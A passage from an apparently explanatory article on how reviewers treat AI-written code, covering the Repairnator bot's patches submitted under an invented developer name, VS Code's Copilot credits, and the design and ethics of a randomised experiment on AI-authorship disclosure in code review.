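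The researchers warn that the classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. A neutral tone can also mean the reviewer is less engaged. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 27.7% of respondents who gave a substantive answer about communication described more direct, less educational feedback on AI-authored work. One called such reviews "purely transactional". None of this shows whether reviewers were less willing to merge the code.

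### Repairnator's hidden identity

In an early field case, Martin Monperrus and colleagues built Repairnator, a program that looked for open-source Java projects with failing automated tests and tried to generate patches. They proposed the patches on GitHub as the work of an invented developer, Luc Esape, because they thought maintainers might be prejudiced against a bot. Maintainers merged five of the patches in the first half of 2018, and the team later revealed that a program had written them.

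This showed that maintainers would sometimes accept a machine's patch when they thought a person had written it. But the team did not submit comparable patches under the bot's own name, so nobody knows whether maintainers would have merged those five if they had known a bot wrote them. Using an invented author also caused a practical problem when one project, Eclipse Ditto, asked the contributor to sign a legal agreement, which a fictional person can't do.

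VS Code did the reverse in April 2026, when it credited Copilot for human-written code. Researchers could in principle compare merge rates before and after Microsoft turned the credits on by default, but they would have to rule out other changes over the same weeks, and many reviewers may never have noticed the credit.

### What a randomised field experiment would need

The least deceptive design would use AI-written pull requests at a company whose developers had agreed to take part. The review tool would show a truthful AI disclosure to a random half of the reviewers and no statement about authorship to the rest. It would also hide other clues to AI authorship, such as co-author trailers and branch names. The same named developer would be responsible for the change in both conditions.

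Randomly assigning reviewers to conditions is better than randomly assigning individual pull requests, because a reviewer who sees a disclosure on some changes would probably assume that people had written the others. But it requires a larger experiment. If decisions were independent, detecting a fall in the merge rate from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 pull requests per condition. If each reviewer handled 20 and the correlation between their decisions were 0.05, it would take about 2,130 per condition, or 106 reviewers.

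The main outcome could be whether the reviewer approves the change within 30 days. The researchers could track later bug reports to identify faulty changes, but only in merged code. For rejected changes, independent experts who did not know the label could examine a random sample.

This design would only compare disclosing AI use with not disclosing it. Labelling the same code as human-written would be false, which is much harder to justify in real review than in a laboratory. A reviewer might approve code for a live system because they trust the colleague whose name is on it, and that colleague might be blamed if it fails. A false AI label could harm the author too, since engineers at the Chinese company rated AI users as less competent.

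In open-source projects, the experiment would also take up volunteers' time and could break their rules. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of AI policies in popular GitHub projects, in which 51% of the 118 policies required disclosure. Planting bugs would be worse. After researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers without telling them, the maintainers banned contributions from the university in 2021, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

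Asking for consent solves part of the problem, but people who know the study is about AI labels may pay unusual attention to them. The researchers could ask for consent to a broader programme of experiments on the review tool and explain the details afterwards. They could also have a second reviewer, who always knows the true authorship, check every change before it goes live, and measure only the first reviewer's decision. That would protect the company's software, but first reviewers who knew about the extra check might be less careful.
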